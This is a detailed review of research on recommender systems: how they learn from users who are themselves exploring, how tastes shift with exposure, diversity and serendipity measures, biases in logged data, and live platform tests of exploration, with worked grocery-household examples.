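A recommender can usually only suggest an item, which the user then accepts or refuses. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) ask how long a system needs to find the best option for a user who is also exploring. The system sees only whether the user accepts each recommendation. The user keeps a confidence interval for each option, a range that probably contains its true value. She refuses a recommendation only when the whole interval for some other option lies above the interval for the recommended one.

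A user's acceptance reveals little about her tastes, because she accepts both what she likes and what she is unsure about. A refusal is more informative, but an early one may be a mistake. If the first few spinach dinners go wrong, she may refuse spinach even if it is the food she would have liked best. With the UCB algorithm's standard confidence intervals, the chance that an interval misses the true value shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recommendations she has accepted so far. The system must therefore wait for on the order of 1/δ acceptances before it can trust her refusals with a risk of error of at most δ.

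A system that saw the payoffs would need only on the order of log(1/δ) rounds, because it could set its own standard of evidence, which it cannot do for the user, and because the chance that an average is misleading falls exponentially as data accumulate.

The proposed algorithm first collects acceptances, moving on when the user refuses an option but returning to it later. Once she has enough experience, it recommends whichever option she has accepted least and drops each option at its first refusal until one is left. For ten options and standard intervals, the first stage takes 400 acceptances for a 5% risk of error, 2,000 for 1% and 20,000 for 0.1%. At one dinner a day, 400 acceptances take over a year. The number grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the risk of error, and Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The first stage is shorter for users who are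 more willing to explore, because their wider intervals produce fewer mistaken refusals, but these users take longer to rule anything out.

When there are too many items to try one by one, users have to judge new items by their resemblance to familiar ones. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how a user's mistaken estimate can persist. The system recommends the best item, she turns it down because her estimate is wrong, and her estimate stays wrong because she never tries the item. In the paper's model, the system offers two items at a time and sees which one she picks. It can learn from a user who is still learning, but her pace limits how quickly it does so. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(1/2+γ), where γ runs from 0 for a user whose estimates improve quickly to 1/2 for one whose estimates never settle. Over 10,000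 rounds, ignoring constants, regret would be 100 when γ is 0 and 10,000 when γ is 1/2.

Helping people can be difficult even when they know what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that sees what such a person does in each round and how well the round went, but not what the person wanted in that round. The two have to develop a shared code. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for this problem. Over a long run, these earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed code would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, an unproven equality that would let randomized algorithms solve many notoriously hard problems efficiently.

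The guarantee requires that nothing the pair does affects what the person wants later. Suppose a household may want soup, pizza or spinach on a given night but has only two buttons to press. In hindsight, some fixed code would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. An adversary that picks each night's want after studying how the pair has played can limit them to being right half the time, so they score at least a sixth of a point less per night than that code, indefinitely. Real tastes aren't adversarial, and a household that slowly comes to like spinach might be far easier to assist. But the proof shows that the guarantee fails if tastes can respond to the assistant in any way at all, so models of changing tastes have to specify how they respond.

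### Tastes that depend on past choices

Psychologists have studied several ways that experience can change people's tastes. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) cites a study in which each additional exposure raised ratings by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The increase was only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Another is hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to something and their enjoyment drifts back towards its old level.

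*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) presents a bandit model that can accommodate many ways past choices might shape a person's preferences. In each round, the recommender shows a menu of k items out of n, and the person picks one. Each item has a score between 0 and 1, and the probability that the person picks an item on the menu is its score divided by the menu's total score. The scores depend on the person's memory, which is the share of past choices that went to each item. The recommender earns a reward that depends on the item picked, and must also keep the person's overall consumption varied.

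The recommender only partly controls what people consume. Suppose it shows a household two foods at a time, and the current scores are 0.8 for soup, 0.4 for pizza and 0.2 for spinach. The goal is for the household to eat each a third of the time, but that isn't possible yet with these scores. Even if spinach is on every menu, a household that sees soup often enough to pick it a third of the time will pick spinach only about 28% of the time.

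Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, give a general test. To reach a mix in which item i has share xᵢ, the item needs a "menu time" of

μᵢ = k · (xᵢ / fᵢ) / Σⱼ (xⱼ / fⱼ),

where fᵢ is its current score and the sum runs over all items. The recommender can produce the mix, on average, exactly when no item needs a menu time above 1. In the example, soup needs 0.29, pizza 0.57 and spinach 1.14. If the household comes to like spinach better and its score rises to 0.4, the figures become 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, and the equal mix is within reach.

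What a recommender can achieve depends on what people chose earlier, and some early choices are very hard to undo. After 100 soup dinners, a household needs 100 dinners of something else before soup makes up only half of the household's memory. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can keep up with the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it is given the exact rule for how tastes respond. In their counterexample, the recommender can get good results later only by committing early to an irreversible path, before it has enough information to identify the better one.

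They therefore compare the recommender only with mixes that it can produce from any history. Varied mixes tend to qualify. If no score ever falls below some minimum λ and each menu has k items, the formula implies that an even spread over any k/λ or more items is always reachable, because the recommender can make up for a low score by showing the item more often. With menus of ten and a minimum score of 0.05, an even spread over any 200 or more items is reachable. A mix concentrated on a few items may not be, because an unpopular item could need more menu time than is available.

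Varied menus also help the recommender learn. Its algorithm first steers the household's memory to several points near an even mix and observes how the scores change. It then uses these observations to choose menus, and its regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). Learning the same thing from widely separated diets could take exponentially longer as the number of diets grows, because each swing in the household's average takes longer than the last. The algorithm works only if behaviour near the even mix is enough to predict behaviour elsewhere, which may not be true of real eaters.

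In the 2024 model, people gradually forget, so each past choice loses weight by a constant factor every round. With a factor of 0.9, seven other dinners in a row, rather than 100, are enough to push soup below half of the household's memory. Agarwal and Brown show that if scores also rise roughly in line with familiarity, a recommender can compete with nearly every possible mix, including very narrow ones. Forgetting lets a household get out of a soup habit, but it also lets an app lead the household into another habit. The regret bounds don't settle whether an app should steer the household's tastes at all, which is a question about aims.

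### What should happen after the exposure ends

Suppose the household has eaten 100 soup dinners and then gets 30 spinach dinners through a subsidy. Afterwards the shop runs out of spinach for 60 dinners, then stocks it again at the subsidized price. The models make different predictions about what the household does next.

| Model | When the 30 dinners end | When spinach returns |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, learning complete | Knows whether it likes spinach | Buys it at once if it does, and not otherwise |
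| Discovery, learning cut short | May still have the wrong estimate | Repeats the mistake until it tries spinach again |
| Change, all past dinners count equally | Spinach is 23% of its memory | Spinach is 16% of its memory, so much of the effect remains |
| Change, with a forgetting factor of 0.9 | Spinach is 96% of its memory | Spinach is 0.2% of its memory, so the taste has to form again |

If spinach never runs out, the models are much harder to tell apart, so continued buying is weak evidence of discovery. A household that has discovered a taste for spinach keeps buying it, but so may one whose liking depends on recent dinners, because each purchase renews the habit.

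A drop in purchases after the subsidy ends can also mislead, because the price rises and a household that has learned it loves spinach may still be unable to afford it. It is fairer to compare the household's purchases with those of similar households that face the same price but never had the subsidy.

Differences between households also help distinguish discovery from mere exposure. If households are discovering their tastes, the odds used earlier imply that about a quarter will find that they prefer spinach and the rest will go back to soup. If mere exposure is at work, liking for spinach should rise a little in most households. Either pattern could raise average spinach purchases, so an experiment that reports only the average can't separate them.

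## Diversity and serendipity objectives, tested offline, in simulation and by survey

An exploring recommender shows a household spinach partly to learn whether the household likes it, so there is less reason to show it once that is known. Designers can also introduce unfamiliar items by adding diversity to the objective used to score a list. Because this objective rewards variety itself, the recommender may keep showing spinach after the household has turned it down a hundred times. It may also learn very little. A page with soup, pizza and ice cream is varied, but if the household has bought all three for years, its response provides almost no new information. The recommender would learn more from a page of five unfamiliar soups, even though that page is less varied.

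### Four measures of a good list

Researchers use many versions of these measures. The table gives simple ones for a list of k items.

| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Average of 1 − sim(i, j) over all pairs of items | Items that differ from each other |
| Novelty | (1/k) Σ (1 − p(i)) | Items that few people have used |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | Σ h(g) · ln(h(g)/q(g)), over categories g | A list with the same mix as the person's history |
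| Serendipity | (1/k) Σ u(i) · r(i) | Items that are both unexpected and welcome |

Here sim(i, j) is the similarity of two items, from 0 to 1, and p(i) is the share of users who have already used item i. Category g makes up a share h(g) of the user's history and q(g) of the list. For serendipity, u(i) is 1 if a basic recommender, such as a best-seller list, would have left the item out, and r(i) is 1 if the user likes it. Each is 0 otherwise.

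Calibration preserves the effects of past constraints. If the household's dinners were 60% soup, 30% pizza and 10% crisps, only a list with those proportions has zero calibration error, and that list contains no spinach. Novelty depends on what other people have used, so spinach scores low if most customers buy it, even if this household has never tried it.

### Re-ranking a short list

A common way to add variety is maximal marginal relevance, which builds a list one item at a time. At each step it picks the item with the highest value of

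λ · rel(i) − (1 − λ) · max sim(i, j), with the maximum over the items j already on the list,

where rel(i) is the estimated relevance of the item and λ sets how much relevance counts.

Suppose the app has room for three dinners and λ is 0.5. The similarity is 0.8 between any two soups, 0.3 between soup and pizza, and 0.1 between spinach and anything else.

| Dinner | Estimated relevance | Score for second place | Score for third place |
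|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato soup | 0.90 | already first | already first |
| Chicken soup | 0.85 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Lentil soup | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Pizza | 0.60 | 0.15 | already second |
| Spinach | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If it ranked by relevance alone, the app would show three soups. With re-ranking, it shows tomato soup, pizza and spinach, which raises the list's diversity from 0.2 to 0.83 and lowers its average estimated relevance from 0.85 to 0.6. The result is sensitive to λ. At λ = 0.6, chicken soup replaces spinach in third place.

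Re-ranking gives the estimate of 0.3 for spinach less weight but doesn't correct it. The estimate may be low only because the shop never stocked spinach.

### Why past logs make poor tests

To test a recommender offline, researchers usually hide part of a log of past choices and check how well the system predicts the hidden part. The log contains no responses to items a user never saw, so the test can't show whether the user would have liked them.

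*Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) illustrates the problem with an example in which horror lovers rate every horror film 5 and every romance 1, while romance lovers do the opposite. Both groups rate dramas 3, and people mostly rate films they like. If 90% of the logged ratings are for the user's favourite genre and the rest are split evenly between the other two, a useless recommender that predicts 5 for everything would be off by only 0.3 stars on average on those ratings. Over a whole catalogue with equal numbers of each genre, it would be off by 2 stars.

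Researchers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to responses that the system rarely collects. But weighting can't help with items the system never shows, and a few heavily weighted responses can dominate the result. In one simulation in *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), weighting by the exact display probabilities reduced the log's information to what 5.3% of it would normally hold.

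### Showing people items at random

Random exposure avoids the problem, because neither the user nor the system chooses the items. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues tried it in 2006 with listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service (*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, 2012). Each participant was given thirty-second clips of ten songs, drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and rated the songs. The researchers compared these ratings with those that 5,400 of the participants had already chosen to give in their normal use of the service.

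Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. The survey setting probably doesn't explain the difference, because about 1,700 of the random ratings were for songs the same person had rated before, and the two ratings agreed well. The researchers estimated that a listener's rating had a 22.5% chance of being in the log if they would give the song five stars, and a 1.4% chance if they would give it one. Reluctance to rate bad songs probably explains little of this, since 78% of listeners said they rated songs they hated "very often". But listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked, so they would have heard fewer songs they hated.

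A small amount of random data greatly improved predictions. A standard model trained on the self-chosen ratings was off by 1.21 stars on the random songs. When Marlin and colleagues gave the model estimates, based on 400 participants, of how likely a rating was to be in the log, the error fell to 0.71. Making the standard model more complex improved its fit to the self-chosen ratings but made its predictions for random songs slightly worse.

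*Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) reports the same pattern for coats. Online workers' ratings of coats they had picked themselves were distributed very differently from their ratings of randomly selected coats. Researchers still use the Yahoo ratings as a test. *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (2026) trained several models on the ratings of self-chosen items and found that all of them came closer to the ratings of randomly selected items than to the ratings they were trained on.

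But even random ratings are incomplete evidence of what people would choose. All 1,000 songs already had at least 500 ratings, so the study left out obscure music. And a thirty-second clip gives only a first impression, which may be a poor guide to what someone would think of a song after a month.

*KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a newer dataset that records behaviour instead of ratings. It comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 300 million daily users. For just over two weeks, the app occasionally replaced one video in a user's recommendations with one picked at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling the user. The dataset contains 1,186,059 of these replacements, shown to 27,285 people.

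Zhang and colleagues used this dataset to compare random and ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, users watched 13% of a video the app inserted at random and 34% of one it recommended normally. Most of the gap remained when the researchers compared random and normal showings of the same video, so the normal system was probably matching videos to people who would like them, not just favouring better videos. The comparison can't prove this, because the two kinds of showing may also have differed in timing, position and the user's mood.

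Averages from the normal log therefore greatly overstate how much of a video a randomly chosen user would watch, but they are more reliable for ranking. The order of 38 video categories by watch time was similar in both sets of data (correlation 0.78), though the order by clicks was less so (0.44). Zhang and colleagues also showed that the bias can be stable enough to correct. They measured the gap for each category in one period and used it to correct the next, which cut the average error from 0.185 to 0.025.

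### Variety for each person and for everyone together

A recommender can make each person's consumption more varied while making different people's consumption more alike, a pattern researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose one household eats only soup, another only pizza and a third only crisps. If an app persuades all three to alternate between soup and pizza, each household eats two foods instead of one, but all three eat the same two and nobody eats crisps any more.

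Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, ran a simulation using purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Over 24 simulated months, users chose some items from a list of 20 recommendations and the rest on their own from a mix of popular, familiar and unknown items. The recommender was retrained on these choices every month. The researchers tested eight recommenders and five levels of reliance on recommendations, from 0% to 100%.

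They measured how unevenly a user's consumption was spread with the Gini coefficient,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d²w̄),

where wᵢ is the number of times the user has consumed item i, d is the number of different items they have consumed, and w̄ is the average of the counts. G is 0 when the user consumes every item equally often and approaches 1 when one item out of many dominates. Applied to everyone's combined consumption, the same formula measures how concentrated the whole system is.

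At the end of the simulation, music listeners who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly. The effect on shoppers was small and depended on the recommender. Across the whole system, shopping generally became more concentrated as reliance on recommendations rose. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did.

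Within each run, however, individual consumption became steadily less even at every level of reliance. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

The simulation only partly supports this. Consumption became more uneven at every level of reliance on recommendations, including zero, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. Some of the unevenness may come from the rule for users' own choices, which takes 40% of the candidates from things they have bought before.

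The Gini coefficient can also rise, indicating narrower consumption, when someone tries something new. A household that has eaten 50 soup dinners and 50 pizzas scores 0, which means perfectly even. After one spinach dinner, its score rises to 0.32. A household that eats only soup also scores 0. Barlacchi and colleagues report a related problem in the music data, where one recommender lowered individual Gini scores mainly by shifting people's attention among artists they already played.

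The simulated users also can't discover that they like something, because their own choices depend on popularity, habit and chance. The simulation therefore can't show whether wider exposure would change what real people choose in the long run.

### A language model as the recommender

A language model is trained on text about far more products than any one shop sells, so it might suggest things that a system using only the shop's records never would. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, both now several generations old. They gave each model a user's history, asked for 50 recommendations and scored the top ten.

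For books, ChatGPT-4 was more accurate than every standard recommender in the test. Across all users, its lists included 1,004 of the 2,234 titles, whereas those of a simple method based on similar items included 2,141. For films, its lists included 553 of 1,862 titles, whereas those of the most accurate standard recommender included 744. These counts combine all users' lists, so each user's list could still be narrow.

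ChatGPT-4 also had the highest novelty scores for books, but the scores count only relevant recommendations. Random recommendations came last on novelty even though they were far more obscure. The books ChatGPT-4 recommended had an average of 40 past interactions, compared with 7 for the most accurate recommender based on book features. ChatGPT-4's lead on novelty therefore seems to come largely from its accuracy. That accuracy may be inflated for films, since Di Palma and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 had memorized about 81% of a related film dataset.

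### Asking people about serendipity

Researchers can use surveys to ask people whether a surprise was welcome. In *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed each participant one recommended product on the Chinese shopping app Taobao and analysed 2,401 responses. People found a product more serendipitous when it was new, unexpected, relevant and well timed. Those who found a product serendipitous were more satisfied with the recommendation and more inclined to buy. The link between serendipity and satisfaction was stronger among curious people.

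Part of that link may come from the survey's wording. It asked about serendipity with the word *jingxi*, which means a pleasant surprise, so anyone who agreed had already said they were pleased. The survey also measured people's immediate intention to buy, which may not match what they later bought. By contrast, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 475 users of a film recommender in which most kinds of serendipity broadened users' preferences but none affected their satisfaction.

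In a survey of over 10,000 users, Wang, Chen and Yang found that the features that make a product seem serendipitous depend partly on the user's personality and curiosity (*The Impacts of Item Features and User Characteristics on Users' Perceived Serendipity*, 2020).

Studies of serendipity are hard to compare because their survey questions differ so much. *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) lists seven sets of these questions. Some cover surprise and interest, while the most widely used set covers only novelty, so it can't distinguish a welcome find from something merely unfamiliar. Binst and Smets wrote a new questionnaire and revised it over 27 interviews until people understood the questions as intended.

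*What Is Serendipity?* (Binst, Michiels and Smets, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people and concludes that a serendipitous find feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. A song that brings back someone's childhood can qualify, and so can a video that starts an interest in foraging. Only the video gives the person a new interest, so a high serendipity score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's tastes have broadened. Deployed systems often can't ask users how a recommendation felt. A Taobao system described in *Bursting Filter Bubble* (Xi, Weng and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a product as serendipitous if the user clicks on it and hasn't recently seen its category.

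### Options outside the catalogue

A system can score perfectly on diversity across its catalogue without offering a constrained user anything they lack. Suppose the household's shop sells thirty kinds of tinned and frozen food, and the app shows each equally often. The app covers 100% of the catalogue with a Gini coefficient of 0, but the household still can't buy spinach. Showing items at random wouldn't help, because the app can only choose from what the shop sells.

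ChatGPT suggested items from outside the catalogue, including 2,740 books. Di Palma and colleagues excluded these items from the scoring to keep the comparison with standard recommenders fair. All of them ranked below the top ten, so excluding them did not change the scores. But a suggestion from outside the catalogue may be the most useful one for a household whose shop sells no vegetables.

Adding spinach to the catalogue may not be enough if the household can't afford it. None of the four measures includes price, so the app's diversity score would be the same whether or not the household could buy what it saw.

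## Live platform tests of what exploration gains and costs

Surveys and simulations can't show how people respond when a platform changes what it displays, so companies usually run A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users a new version of the system and compare them with users who keep the old one. This comparison is biased against exploration because the users who get the new version experience the downsides of exploration, while both groups share many of its benefits.

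### Why an ordinary A/B test undervalues exploration

Suppose the grocery app shows spinach to a random 5% of households, in a slot that would otherwise have gone to soup. These households lose c on average, because most of them would have preferred the soup. From their responses, the app learns which kinds of household like spinach, and it starts recommending spinach to such households in both groups. If that knowledge is worth g to the average household, the exploring group ends up with g − c and the other group with g. The test therefore shows a loss of c, however large g is. If c is 1 and g is 3, exploration looks harmful even though it leaves the exploring households 2 better off than they would be without it.

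A test can understate the benefit of exploration because users in the comparison group get some of it too. Both versions train on the same pooled data and draw on the same catalogue, so an item that wins an audience among exploring users becomes easier to recommend to everyone. The costs also come first, while the benefits may take months to build up. Su and colleagues point out that the 1% to 5% of traffic in a typical test produces too little new data to change the model much, so the test also understates how much a full launch would improve it.

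Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this leakage in a test that randomized whole countries. The recommender boosted recently published content in the treated countries. Users in untreated countries engaged more with the boosted content if their country's past consumption had overlapped more with that of the treated countries.

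A company can reduce the leakage by training each version only on its own group's data, by also splitting the catalogue, or by keeping users with similar tastes in the same group. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, each design reduced the bias somewhat. But a recommender performs worse with less data or fewer items, and the drop may be larger for one version than the other, which creates a new bias. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that completely isolating the two groups is often infeasible.

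### Splitting the catalogue along with the users

Su and colleagues used a split catalogue to test exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. The design works like this:

1. Randomly assign an equal share of users and videos to each group, for example 5% of both. All videos from one provider go to the same group.
2. Show users only videos assigned to their own group.
3. In the exploring group, reserve some slots for new and little-watched videos. In the other group, let the usual recommender fill every slot.
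4. When a video has received a set number of positive responses, stop giving it reserved slots, and count the positive responses it gets from then on.

The share of users in the test has to match the share of the catalogue they explore. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each video would get only about a twentieth of the exploration it would get after a full launch.

Within a week of leaving the reserved slots, 119.4% more videos in the exploring group had passed 100 positive responses, and 58.5% more had passed 1,000. Over three months, the number of videos that passed 10,000, 1 million and 10 million responses rose by 48.2%, 51.0% and 53.8%, respectively. So exploration found future hits as well as videos with a modest following. Part of the short-term gap arose because providers made more videos that attracted an audience when the system gave new work exposure.

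The new hits may have taken attention from other videos, so a count of successful videos doesn't show that users were better off. The researchers therefore ran a separate four-week test in which they hid a random share of the catalogue from each user. Each user had a different set of hidden videos, which stayed the same throughout the test. To keep the number of candidates constant, the system nominated more videos before removing the hidden ones. If it hid 20%, for example, it nominated 1.25 times as many.

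The outcome was the number of people each day who had an interaction that the platform predicted they would rate as satisfying. This number fell more when the system hid more of the catalogue, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The number fell roughly linearly as fewer videos were discoverable. Su and colleagues infer that exploration improves users' experience in the long run by enlarging the catalogue.

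That inference is weaker than the two experiments behind it. Hiding videos at random removes some of a person's favourites, whereas exploration adds videos that had no audience before. The gain from adding a thousand videos could therefore be much smaller than the loss from hiding a thousand. Su and colleagues warn that the line may hold only over a limited range and that the benefit may level off.

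### A bandit on top of a neural network

Reserved slots are a crude way to explore, because they ignore how uncertain the system is about each video. Su and colleagues also tested a neural linear bandit, which adds Thompson sampling to an existing neural network. The network summarizes each pairing of user and video as a list of 128 numbers, φ, and predicts whether the user will finish the video. The bandit replaces that prediction with a random draw from a normal distribution with

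mean m and variance σ²·φᵀΣ⁻¹φ,

where m is the network's own prediction, before its conversion to a probability, and σ² sets the overall amount of exploration. The matrix Σ of past pairings works as in LinUCB, raising the variance for unfamiliar ones. The system then ranks videos by their draws. To save computation, it inverts the matrix only once per training run instead of after every response.

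With a split catalogue, the bandit raised the number of videos that passed 100 positive responses within a week by 5.33%, and the number that passed 1,000 by 5.66%. In an ordinary six-week A/B test, the number of satisfied daily users also rose, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics. So an ordinary test can still detect direct benefits to the people who see the exploratory videos. Su and colleagues suggest that users on this platform may simply like fresh videos.

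The bandit's uncertainty estimates were higher for newer and less popular videos, but they had almost no correlation with how active a user was (0.02). They therefore did little to increase exploration for users with less data, which is a drawback for a household with a short record.

Another experiment measured the value of exploration data on its own. The team collected data from an exploring system and a non-exploring one, trained a separate model on each dataset, and then served both models without any exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploration data, and its advantage was still growing after three months.

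### Separating the videos from the data

Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, measured both effects in one experiment on Facebook Watch, a video service with over 1.25 billion monthly viewers. Their system, Personalized Interest Exploration, finds creators the user has never engaged with whose audiences overlap with those of creators the user likes. It chooses among them by Thompson sampling.

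The researchers divided users into four groups. Two groups got exploratory videos, which made up about 6% of what they saw, and two did not. Within each pair, one group's recommender had trained on exploration data and the other's had not. The researchers kept the amount of training data equal by removing some ordinary data from the set that included exploration data.

The main outcome was "strong connections", meaning that a user engaged repeatedly with the same creator within a set period. The table compares three of the groups with the group that got neither exploratory videos nor a model trained on exploration data.

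| What the group got | Strong connections | Strong connections with new creators | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | +0.55% | +0.11% | −0.53% |
| Exploration data only | No clear change | No clear change | +0.28% |
| Both | +3.50% | +0.85% | No clear change |

An A/B test that compared only the first group with the baseline would have shown mostly the loss of engagement. The second group benefited from other people's exploration without watching any exploratory videos.

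The combined effect on connections was much larger than the sum of the separate effects. One likely reason is that a model trained on exploration data can, for example, recommend more basketball videos after someone enjoys a first one, whereas a model not trained on that response would keep making the same recommendations as before. However, showing the same creator repeatedly can also produce repeated engagement, so a strong connection is only indirect evidence of a new interest. Neither viewing time nor retention changed significantly during the four-week test.

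### What followed

Later systems have tried to explore more efficiently. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) used the split-catalogue design to test a system that enlarged the pool of recommendable items while showing fewer exploratory items, and users' satisfaction rose. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) criticizes neural linear bandits for learning only from the moves users already make between interests on the platform, so they stay inside the feedback loop.

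Pinterest considered the split-catalogue design and rejected it. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting every catalogue across the company's search and recommendation pages would cost too much. Users who can see only a small part of the catalogue also have a worse experience, so the test can't accurately measure how a change would affect them on the full site, and the company can't run many such tests at once.

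Pinterest instead keeps a long-term comparison group that sees only content created before the test began. Everyone else also gets new content, but Pinterest removes an equal amount of content at random from their pool to keep the two pools the same size. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that long-term gains in retention outweighed the short-term losses from exploration. This comparison can't separate the benefit of exploring from the benefit of having new content, since a site with no new posts for months would probably lose users however well it recommended old ones.

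They also found that their models were biased against new content, partly because they relied heavily on past engagement and treated missing information as negative. Correcting this bias reduced the need for deliberate exploration. Together, the changes increased the number of times users saw fresh content by 350%.

Even so, some items may never get a trial. Pinterest can't test everything people upload, so it scores each new item by

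(αN + e) / (N + n),

where α is the engagement rate that a model predicts, N is the weight on that prediction, and e is the number of positive responses in n showings. The highest-scoring items enter the pool for exploration. If N is 100, an item with a predicted rate of 5% and no positive responses in 100 showings drops to 2.5%. An item that starts at 2% may never enter the pool, in which case nobody will find out whether the prediction was wrong. This is the greedy learner's problem again, at an earlier stage.

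### Language models that suggest unfamiliar items

Several platforms now use language models to propose items that a person's history alone would not suggest. SERAL, the Taobao system described by Xi and colleagues, condenses a shopper's long history into a short profile. A small language model then writes the title of a product that might pleasantly surprise the shopper, and the system looks for similar products in the catalogue. It stores the results for up to a day and gives them extra weight in the final ranking.

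Xi and colleagues ran two live tests with different comparison groups.

| Outcome | Two weeks, compared with an earlier serendipity system | Four months, compared with no serendipity system |
|---|---|---|
| Serendipitous items as a share of those shown | +5.7 points | +17.36 points |
| Clicks on serendipitous items | +29.56% | +819.9% |
| All purchases | −0.71% | +0.98% |
| Users who scrolled past 200 items | +0.14% | +3.04% |

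The 29.56% rise in clicks came mostly from showing more of these items. Their share of all items shown rose 31%, from 18.33% to 24.03%, so shoppers were about as likely as before to click on each one. The definition of serendipity was also loose. An item could qualify if its category, brand or seller had not appeared in the user's last ten days of visits, so a familiar soup from an unfamiliar seller could count.

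The two purchase figures come from different comparisons, so they don't show an early loss turning into a later gain. The short test measured what the language model added to a system that already promoted serendipity, while the long test compared the full set of serendipity features with none. The long test is better evidence that such features can increase purchases, but it doesn't show how much the language model contributed.

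*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports smaller effects on Dewu, another Chinese shopping app. In a test on 10% of users, two measures of novelty rose by 4.62% and 4.85%, while engagement measures rose by 0.3% or less. Once users had responded to the new items, other parts of the recommender also picked up the new interests, so counting only the serendipity system's items would understate its effect.

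Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, tested a similar idea on a Google video platform with billions of users. A language model reads the titles of videos a person has watched, summarizes the person's interests and suggests three new topics related to each interest. The system picks one existing interest and one new topic at random, finds videos for both, and passes them to the normal ranking model, which selects what to show.

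Over more than 30 days, watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04%, and the number of active users rose by 0.03%. These effects are tiny, but on a platform of that size they add up to a lot of viewing. Most of the gain in satisfying watch time came from casual users.

Videos from the new topics got 40.91% fewer impressions than videos from existing interests, but users were 13.6% more likely to watch them once shown. Together, these figures imply about a third fewer views. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking model is poor at surfacing novel videos.

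That may be right, but a ranking model that works perfectly could produce the same figures. Suppose the model shows every video that has at least a 10% chance of being watched. If most exploratory candidates have almost no chance of being watched and a few have a high chance, it will show only the few, and people will watch those often. Showing more would then mean showing videos that almost nobody would watch. To tell the explanations apart, Google could show a random sample of the exploratory videos that the ranking model rejected and measure how often people watch them.

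### What Netflix gains from targeting

Random recommendations would provide the cleanest data, but *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using them throughout Netflix would be expensive. The researchers fitted a model to the viewing of about 2 million US users over 35 days in 2025. In the model, a title's appeal depends on the user's taste, inferred from viewing history, and increases if Netflix recommends it. They then simulated other ways of choosing recommendations.

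| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| An older personalized method | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user plays anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, so it rises when a few titles dominate. Random recommendations reduce engagement the most and spread viewing only slightly more widely than the current system does.

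The model may explain why exposure alone achieves so little. Recommending a title to an average user nearly triples the chance that they watch it, but that chance is very low to begin with. Zielnicki and colleagues compared users to whom Netflix recommends a title with average users who don't get the recommendation. Only 6.8% of the difference in viewing came from the general effect of being shown something. The rest arose because Netflix picked people who were already more likely to watch the title or who responded more strongly to the recommendation.

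Netflix didn't run this as a live test, but Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a real experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so. The model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. The model also depended on exploration, since it could separate taste from the effect of recommendations only because Netflix already adds some randomness to what it shows.

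The 16% loss is for a system that makes every recommendation random and gets no benefit from the resulting data, which few people propose. If the loss shrank in proportion, making 6% of recommendations random would reduce engagement by about 1%. On Facebook Watch, where the system chose its exploratory videos with some care, the loss was 0.53% at about the same share. The platforms and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that targeted exploration loses less than random exploration.

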